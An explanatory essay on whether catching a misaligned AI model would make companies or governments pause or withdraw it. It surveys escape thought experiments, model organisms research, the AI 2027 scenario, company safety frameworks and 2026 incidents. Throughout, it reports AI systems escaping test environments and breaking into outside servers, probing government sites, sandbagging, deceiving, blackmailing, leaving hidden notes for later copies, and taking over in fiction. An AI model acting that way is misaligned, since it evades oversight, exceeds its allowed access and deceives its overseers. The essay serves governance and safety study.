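# Would evidence of misalignment make AI companies or governments pause or withdraw models?

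## Why catching a dangerous model might not stop its use

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend or authorise. Companies and outside researchers look for signs of misalignment in frontier models, the most capable of their time. Many of them have assumed that a company with strong evidence of serious misalignment would stop using the model. People disagree about whether companies would in fact stop and whether governments would make them.

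The options for stopping a model depend on whether it is already in use. Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally, for customers, or internally, for the company's own work, such as writing the code for its next model. A company can pause by temporarily halting training or a planned release. It can hold back a finished model it has not yet released. Or it can withdraw a model already in use, which people in the field also call "undeploying" it. A pause delays the company's work, and holding back a model loses the company the income it would have earned. Withdrawal takes away something people already rely on, and if those people are the company's own researchers, it slows the rest of their work.

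### A model caught escaping

In August 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, which studies how to work safely with AI models that may be hostile, published a post titled *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company that uses its models mostly for its own AI research. About 10 million copies run at once, each at ten times human speed, so they match 100 million people in thinking time. He gave a 35% chance that such models would be egregiously misaligned, and then supposed that the company caught one trying to escape.

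The model might be copying its weights, the trained numbers that make it up, to computers outside the company, or hacking the data centre where it runs to use the machines for its own purposes. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that he took both seriously but worried more about the data centre. A model that escapes onto the internet starts with no money and hardly any computing power, whereas the data centre can run every copy at once.

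Catching one copy of a model scheming (secretly working against the developer) ought to count for a lot. Copies of a model share the same weights, so if one is scheming, the rest probably are too. By contrast, if Google found a spy on its staff, it would learn very little about its other employees.

Shlegeris nonetheless expected people at the company to find reasons to carry on. The easiest reason is doubt about what the episode meant. Models learn from human writing, including stories about escaping machines, so a colleague can attribute the attempt to role-play or an accident of training. The essayist Gwern made the same point about an earlier misbehaving chatbot, writing that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation" and that one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that is easy to patch.

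It is less clear how much doubt would remain after an investigation. In the 2025 interview, Shlegeris thought that once a whole safety team was looking at a caught attempt, its members would easily see that it could not have been an accident. This is slightly at odds with the emphasis on ambiguity in 2024. The two views are consistent if the investigators are convinced but the executives are not, which is plausible because the executives answer for the cost of withdrawal and have not studied the logs closely.

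A colleague can also accept that the attempt was real and propose to fix it. The company then looks for the cause, without a very principled method, and trains and deploys a new model with the fix. In a later Redwood Research post, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris guessed that a reasonable observer might then be roughly 60% confident that the new model is scheming. The bad behaviour would no longer be visible, but nobody would know whether the new model still had the aim behind it.

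Even people who accept all of the evidence against a model may keep using it because of their rivals. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that a company might keep using a suspect model because its competitors are more careless and have no plans to slow down, because attempts at international coordination have failed, or because other AIs have already escaped. He thought stopping alone in those conditions would be very dangerous. According to the later Redwood post, even a responsible company might knowingly use a scheming model if the model's work sharply reduced the danger from other companies' AIs. But a reckless company can give exactly the same justification, and outsiders would have a hard time telling it from a responsible one.

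Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarised an economic model of the trap. As two firms scale up a technology, they raise the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm can monitor the other precisely enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has. This is more hopeful than Shlegeris's picture because the race depends on how well the firms can monitor each other, which policy can change. However, the model assumes that the firms know how the risk rises with the technology, which people would be arguing about after an escape attempt.

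AI companies can believe that the technology is dangerous and still race to build it. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), quoted a blog post by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The article appeared within a week of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which the company's leaders presented as a step towards artificial general intelligence.

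Shlegeris thinks companies will not necessarily stop deploying a model they have caught scheming, so safety researchers should plan for developers who knowingly deploy schemers. He allows that a company in this position might at least put a far larger share of its resources into the problem. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people might be counting on a long pause once misalignment showed up, Shlegeris called that extremely implausible. Part of his reason is that he expects companies to suspect their models already by that point. He would be surprised if anyone could get the probability of scheming below 5%, and he doubts that a probability above 5% would keep a model off the company's servers.

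The argument is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the company would lose almost as much as possible by withdrawing its model. In the 2025 version, the company has perhaps 1,000 human research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest model, each running about 15 times as fast as a person, so withdrawal would mean giving up nearly all of its research capacity. A company that caught a model earlier, when people still did most of the work, would lose much less. Withdrawal can also be partial. Shlegeris uses "stop deploying" to mean going back to a small group of users who know that the model cannot be trusted, so the company could still study it. If the company catches the model early, both points make it more likely to stop than the thought experiment implies.

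### What a demonstration can show

Some researchers expect more from evidence and have set out to produce it themselves. A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a particular way, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes the scientific purpose as understanding how the misalignment occurs and whether anyone can remove it.

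*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the August 2023 document by Anthropic researchers that launched the programme, also has a political purpose. It says that if alignment turns out to be hard, somebody will have to ask companies and governments to make sacrifices, such as pausing scaling, and that "undeniable evidence" would help get them to agree. As a precedent, it cites the scientific consensus on ozone-depleting chemicals, which made the Montreal Protocol possible. It argues that with a similar consensus about AI, a company that kept scaling without having dealt with the problem would look much less defensible.

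One proposed experiment shows what such evidence would look like. Researchers would instruct a model to pursue a bad goal, such as telling users that the AI hates them. They would label every input as either training or deployment, and give the model a private scratchpad for its reasoning. They would then train it to be helpful, honest and harmless, judging only its final answers. Afterwards they would switch the label to "deployment" and see whether the bad goal came back. If it did, the model would have behaved well only while its trainers were grading it.

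A sceptic will object that the researchers put the goal in the model themselves. The proposal includes a scale of realism to address this objection. At the bottom, a model can misbehave if someone trains or prompts it to. Higher up, the misbehaviour appears under special conditions that favour it, and then under ordinary training. At the top, it appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. The researchers hoped to start at the bottom, with what they called "spoonfeeding", and work up to the more realistic levels.

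This only partly answers Shlegeris's point about ambiguity. The people in his scenario disagree about whether one particular model's attempt to escape came from a settled aim. An experiment near the bottom of the scale shows that such an aim is possible, which few of them would deny. The researchers conceded that misalignment created in a laboratory might arise by a different mechanism from the real kind, so lessons from one might not carry over to the other. A result at the top of the scale would be much harder to dismiss, because it would concern the sort of training the company actually uses.

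Laboratory work could help counter the proposal to fix the model and carry on. If researchers train a model to hide a bad aim, and the usual remedies remove the symptoms but leave the aim, the absence of symptoms is no longer reassuring. Rivals and governments can also see and repeat published experiments, unlike a company's private discovery of a dangerous model. That matters if the main obstacle is that nobody wants to stop first.

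Readers of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* raised doubts in the comments. One thought that experiments with any spoonfeeding reveal little about what a model would do without it. Another predicted that the researchers might produce dozens of examples, only for people who build AI to excuse each one as "not real misalignment". This reader had already seen plenty of toy examples change nothing, and concluded that AI companies would not care until somebody died.

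Researchers who build model organisms trust that repeatable results will persuade people as they accumulate and nearly all scientists come to agree. Shlegeris doubts that even catching a real model misbehaving would be enough, because he thinks the decision depends as much on competition and what would be lost by stopping as on whether people believe the evidence. The ozone comparison is weakest here because, by the proposal's own account, slowing down means giving up more as AI systems become more capable, and this loss grows while the evidence is still coming in.

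### Whether a warning shot would work

A warning shot is an alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might move people to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, are more pessimistic about warning shots than Shlegeris is about escape attempts. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "maybe" and give several reasons to expect that people would waste one.

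AI developers cannot learn from a failure the way engineers do. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA traced the probable cause to particular wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the spacecraft. Developers produce AI models through automated training and do not understand their inner workings in that much detail, so when a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

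Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the warnings have started and that people have ignored them. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* collects examples: an OpenAI model that broke into the software running its own hacking test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that left hidden notes for later copies of itself, and models from every developer tested that resorted to blackmail or leaks in some staged scenarios. Each came with a reason to dismiss it, such as a contrived setting or a low rate of occurrence, and each made the next one less newsworthy. On this view, people will gradually get used to escape attempts until one succeeds.

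Even a disaster big enough to interrupt the use of dangerous models might lead people to the wrong conclusion. An AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would involve a weaker system, perhaps one that helped a terrorist build a biological weapon. Companies could reply that the danger came from the wrong people having AI, and that the world needed better AI for defence. Similarly, Covid-19 did not end the riskiest virus research, though one might have expected the mere possibility of a laboratory leak to do so. Scientists still argue over whether the pandemic began with such a leak, and the subject has become more partisan.

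*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that shares MIRI's position, turns these worries into criteria. A useful warning has to happen early enough to leave time to respond. It has to be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and people have to blame AI for it and become hostile to further AI development as a result. Someone also needs to have a policy ready. The post applies these criteria to AI-assisted pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning shot would bring an adequate response. It leaves Shlegeris's case, a model caught in the act of escaping, for later work. By these criteria, people would blame AI for the escape, since there is nobody else to accuse, but it would have little visceral effect, since nobody would have been hurt. It might or might not make people hostile to AI development, because the company could present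 the caught escape as proof that its monitoring works.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* offers a serious reply to the most fatalistic part of this. It argues that models bad at deception will plausibly appear before any that are very good at it. These would be caught repeatedly while they were still too weak to do great harm, and researchers could study how the behaviour changed from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in August 2025 that such models had already appeared and little had followed, but that point is weaker now that OpenAI has twice paused training and cancelled a release. Their claim about preparation holds up better. They grant that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government already wanted one, much as officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks.

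### The vote on Agent-4

The fullest account of how such a decision might go is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The scenario is intended as a forecast, and at each step it describes what its writers thought most plausible. It splits into two endings when OpenBrain must decide what to do about a suspect model.

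By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human. An older model, Agent-3, monitors it and notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as though it had been trying to do them badly. Probes that read the model's internal activity keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. Experiments with model organisms show that the company's methods could neither reliably detect scheming nor remove it, but they do not show that Agent-4 is scheming.

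In the *AI 2027* scenario, the safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Their opponents reply that the probes give false alarms, and that a model under constant monitoring in a secure data centre can do little damage anyway. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the decision passes to a committee of company and government representatives. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which the company adds safety training and improves monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

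In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would persuade its members to stop. By 2030 the AIs have killed almost everyone.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. This finally gives the company enough evidence to withdraw the model. Its replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

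The committee has the same evidence in both endings. In the second, public pressure and the members' own fear sway the vote toward slowing down, and the slowdown then produces the proof that justifies withdrawal. In this story, a company that insisted on proof before slowing down would never get it. Both votes are invented, so they aren't evidence of how a real committee would vote. But the story does show how a small, reversible step can produce enough information to justify taking it, which supports pausing early more than waiting until the case for withdrawal is complete.

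The first ending is meant as the more plausible continuation, and the second as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The writers think slowing down is the better choice, though they do not endorse everything that follows it. Their group's later work, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes the competition tighter by giving OpenBrain two strong rivals, each only a month behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group called for a verified slowdown agreed between governments. Under such an agreement, no single company would have to stop first.

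In the later Redwood Research post, Shlegeris describes the least that a reasonable company would do on first finding that a model in real use was scheming. It would tell the public and halt virtually all use of every model of similar or greater ability. It would redeploy them, even internally, only if independent AI safety experts believed that this was the company's best way to reduce risk. Shlegeris doubts that companies will be this careful.

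## What companies have promised, and who could hold them to it

None of the three leading American developers has promised to respond to a scheming model as Shlegeris's reasonable company would. Their published safety frameworks tie levels of risk to required safeguards, and most of the rules depend on capability thresholds. Once a model can do something dangerous enough, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Misalignment concerns what a model is inclined to do, which these thresholds don't measure, so a company can catch a model scheming even if the model hasn't crossed any of them.

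### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), repeated the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other companies were doing.

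Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. The company now keeps two lists of safeguards, one it plans to put in place whatever its rivals do and a more demanding one it recommends to the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps this arrangement.

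The new policy improves on many frameworks by giving misalignment its own entry. The entry applies once people rely heavily on an AI system that has wide access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and skill at deception to plausibly commit sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will first be true of models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. The trigger still depends on ability and access, so a model could meet it without ever having misbehaved. When a model meets it, Anthropic promises to publish what it knows about the model's abilities and tendencies, how it monitors the model, and the overall risk. The industry-wide list sets a higher standard, which is that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee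 it.

Evidence of misalignment might trigger one duty fairly directly. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose misalignment risks well above those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic may redact sensitive details, but it could not keep a detected escape attempt entirely secret. The duty would not require anyone to switch the model off.

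Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both described in an appendix on competitors. First, if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and some of them are careless, which is the race that most people worry about.

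"Highly capable" is also a high bar. Either Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress would have to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it down, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same.

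None of this prevents Anthropic from pausing. Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.1 of the policy, in April, made explicit that the company was free to pause whenever it thought fit. The company now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, even where the appendix does not apply. That is a statement of intent, and outsiders could not show that the company had broken it.

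Anthropic's main stated reason for the change is that if one developer paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Shlegeris expected companies to give this same reason for carrying on. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that government action had been slow and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

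In the same post, Anthropic says it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act, but admits that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A model's hidden aims will probably be even harder to assess than its biological knowledge.

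Critics reply that if a company can drop a promise once keeping it looks likely to hurt the company, the promise was never binding. The timing supports them, because Anthropic gave up the commitment before anything had really tested it. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals press on, has not yet arisen. The old policy did change what the company did, though. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and the company applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. The 2023 promise seems to have worked well as a deadline for manageable safety work, but there is no evidence that it would have held when the choice was between stopping and falling behind.

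### OpenAI's stopping rule

OpenAI has kept a firmer rule, though it isn't about misalignment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model rated Critical could create an unprecedented route to severe harm. It needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

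The weak point is that OpenAI both writes the standard and judges its own compliance. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so by August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that rating for a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that month that the company was rewriting the framework.

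Misalignment matters under this framework only after a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself before using it internally on a large scale. If a model rated High or Critical is able and inclined to undermine its safeguards, for instance by deceiving its overseers, OpenAI must still be able to make a sound case for safety.

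OpenAI lists several claims that could support a safety case: the model cannot act on its own, it has good values, it follows instructions, people and other AIs watch it closely enough, or it lacks the permissions to do harm. Evidence of scheming would badly weaken the claim about values but not the claims about monitoring and permissions. A company could then keep using the model with those safeguards, as the opponents of a freeze propose in *AI 2027*. That may sometimes be the right decision, but it means that catching a model scheming leads to an argument about monitoring instead of a halt to its use.

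The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. It objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also raised the concern that cybersecurity was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment. If a model reached the High level in AI research, the ability that matters most in Shlegeris's scenario, the framework would require only stronger security controls.

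OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than the clause's reputation suggests, and the duty to tell the public is useful. However, OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and standards can still fall a long way if each company only has to be slightly better than the worst.

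OpenAI previously said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Its February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments said it could continue developing a model only if the model scored "high" or below with safeguards in place (OpenAI, 2025). The April 2025 framework replaced those limits with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with new laws, comes closer to addressing misalignment. In it, OpenAI lists loss of control as one of four risk categories and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The tiers for loss of control range from models that deceive only when heavily prompted to models that surpass the best human experts and can evade monitoring. Even these tiers mostly describe what a model could do if it tried. Except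 for self-improvement, OpenAI calls them exploratory and says they may change substantially.

### Google DeepMind and the Seoul pledge

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) places misalignment in the same section as machine-learning research. The levels in that section concern how far a model could automate AI research and how good it is at stealth and at understanding its own situation. These are sensible to measure, because a model that cannot act stealthily cannot scheme very effectively. But they are again abilities, so a clumsy model caught trying to deceive its developers might fall below the level, while a skilled and honest one would be above it.

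The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin, and noted that the company still relies on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders. In the February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic took much the same view a year later.

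All three companies had by then made a plainer promise. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The pledge makes no exception for what competitors do, and it covers risk in general, so a company could count misalignment. But each company sets its own thresholds, and there is no penalty for breaking the pledge. The pledge is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's present position that it cannot meet the industry-wide standard alone, unless Anthropic considers what its rivals are doing when it sets its threshold for intolerable risk.

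Outside graders have given the companies mediocre or poor marks. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very capable AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20% for risk management in 2025. Both sets of scores predate the 2026 revisions, and they measure what companies have published and organised, which is only indirect evidence of what they would do under pressure.

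### Who inside could force a halt

The frameworks leave so much to judgement that who makes the decisions matters a great deal. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. It has instructions to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on development and deployment, and normally tell the board afterwards.

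OpenAI's board has tried to overrule its management once. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him, and the company's charter put its mission ahead of its investors. But they gave no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares at a high valuation. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director, signed the employees' letter. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board had left.

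The episode shows that a board's formal power has little effect if the staff and the main investor can take the company's work elsewhere. It is only indirect evidence of what a board would do about a misaligned model. A law firm's review later concluded that Altman's dismissal had not come from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, though Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, has said that he gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Halting one model is a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees might well accept it if they could see the evidence. If the board kept the evidence secret, it would be in much the same position as the directors were in 2023.

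OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the terms of the company's October 2025 restructuring, the committee can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. This is the clearest power to halt a model that anyone inside these companies holds, and it could be used on evidence of misalignment alone. But the explicit power concerns releases, and the models in Shlegeris's scenario are doing research inside the company, where there may be no release to stop.

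Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it in 2023 to gradually gain the right to choose a majority of the board. The trustees can therefore replace directors who ignore a danger, which is a powerful but slow remedy. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

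The safety policy gives the trustees some more immediate powers. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, they have been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve or refuse the reviewers. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its models add little to the danger that other companies are already creating, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report, which gives the trustees a veto. This puts a check on an argument that a reckless company would use, but only if management admits to relying on it. A report that concluded that the risk was low would not need the Trust's approval.

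Under the policy, these powers don't depend on who owns the company's shares, though the board can rewrite the policy after consulting the Trust. Ownership could still affect how freely the trustees use them. In any publicly traded company, halting an important product would probably affect the share price quickly. The shareholders' power to override the Trust also matters more when investors seeking a return hold more of the votes.

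### What happens to warnings

Boards and trustees can act only on what they know, and they learn much of it from employees. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board and outside experts, and to accept public disclosure if that failed.

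Until spring 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher. He said a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was part of the reason, which the company denied. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had taken second place to products.

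Similar complaints have come from outside OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter describing constant pressure, at the company and elsewhere, to set aside what matters most. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, and their accounts are hard to check. Still, those accounts mostly describe managers hearing warnings but putting other priorities first. Shlegeris expects a company to respond the same way if it catches a model trying to escape.

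Formal channels for staff to raise concerns have improved. Anthropic now lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, updates the board on the reports every quarter and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. It must also show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. Before July 2026 it had to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but it would still be hard to keep 200 people quiet about a misleading report.

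However, these channels exist to catch breaches of the policy, and the policy permits a lot. Suppose an Anthropic employee learned that the company was knowingly using a scheming model for its research. The employee could report a breach if managers had left this out of a risk report or skipped a required approval. But there would be no breach to report if managers had disclosed it, explained why they thought the benefits justified the risk, and obtained the required approvals, unless it was one of the two situations in which Anthropic has promised to delay.

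## What companies did when their models misbehaved

Companies have been withdrawing or restricting misbehaving chatbots for about ten years. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and took it offline within a day because users had taught it to post racist abuse. In February 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened some users and told others it loved them, so Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, found that the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and restored the old version within days. The companies gave up little by making these decisions, and neither had to slow down its research. Nobody depended on Tay, Bing still worked with shorter conversations, and OpenAI had a slightly older version of the same model ready to use.

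The incidents of 2026 were more serious. By then, companies were running their models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and some agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### Training paused

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. During the test, some of them got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, did the rest. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

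OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. According to its technical report on the incident, staff traced a 27 June security alert to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service, and OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

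In this case, the staff who saw the first signs did not think these justified stopping a test, and the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how much the agents were communicating with one another. The evidence hardly reached the stage Shlegeris imagined, in which executives see evidence of an escape and argue about what it means.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), once the company understood what had happened, it immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research tasks in which they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let the tasks resume one by one under stricter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to deploy. The public learned of this pause on 18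 August, apparently after it had ended. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Misalignment was only part of the reason, as OpenAI was also responding to Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking. It announced this on 7 August and, following its safety framework, paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, though Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking ability, and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks.

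Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety. According to the article, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is hard to say whether the break-in alone would have led to the pause. A weaker model that behaved the same way would probably have worried the company less.

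OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also now expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have been expected to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false.

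OpenAI delayed its products only briefly, releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the 7 August announcement. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the company claimed the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, so the pause does not seem to have made OpenAI fall behind its competitors.

Later in September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, reported that the decision came hours after a disclosure by the company on Friday 25 September. OpenAI had said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents did things on federal government websites that nobody had asked them to do. It promised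 to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again in future. This time it also stopped using its most advanced models internally, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, about a week after stopping it, but did not announce this until 23 October. According to OpenAI, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had cut frontier training off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of the new environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. This is decent evidence that the models would find it harder to get out, but not that they were no longer inclined to try. OpenAI had stated explicitly in *Securing our frontier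 model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their alignment training.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

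### A release cancelled

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed honesty among the tests it had failed.

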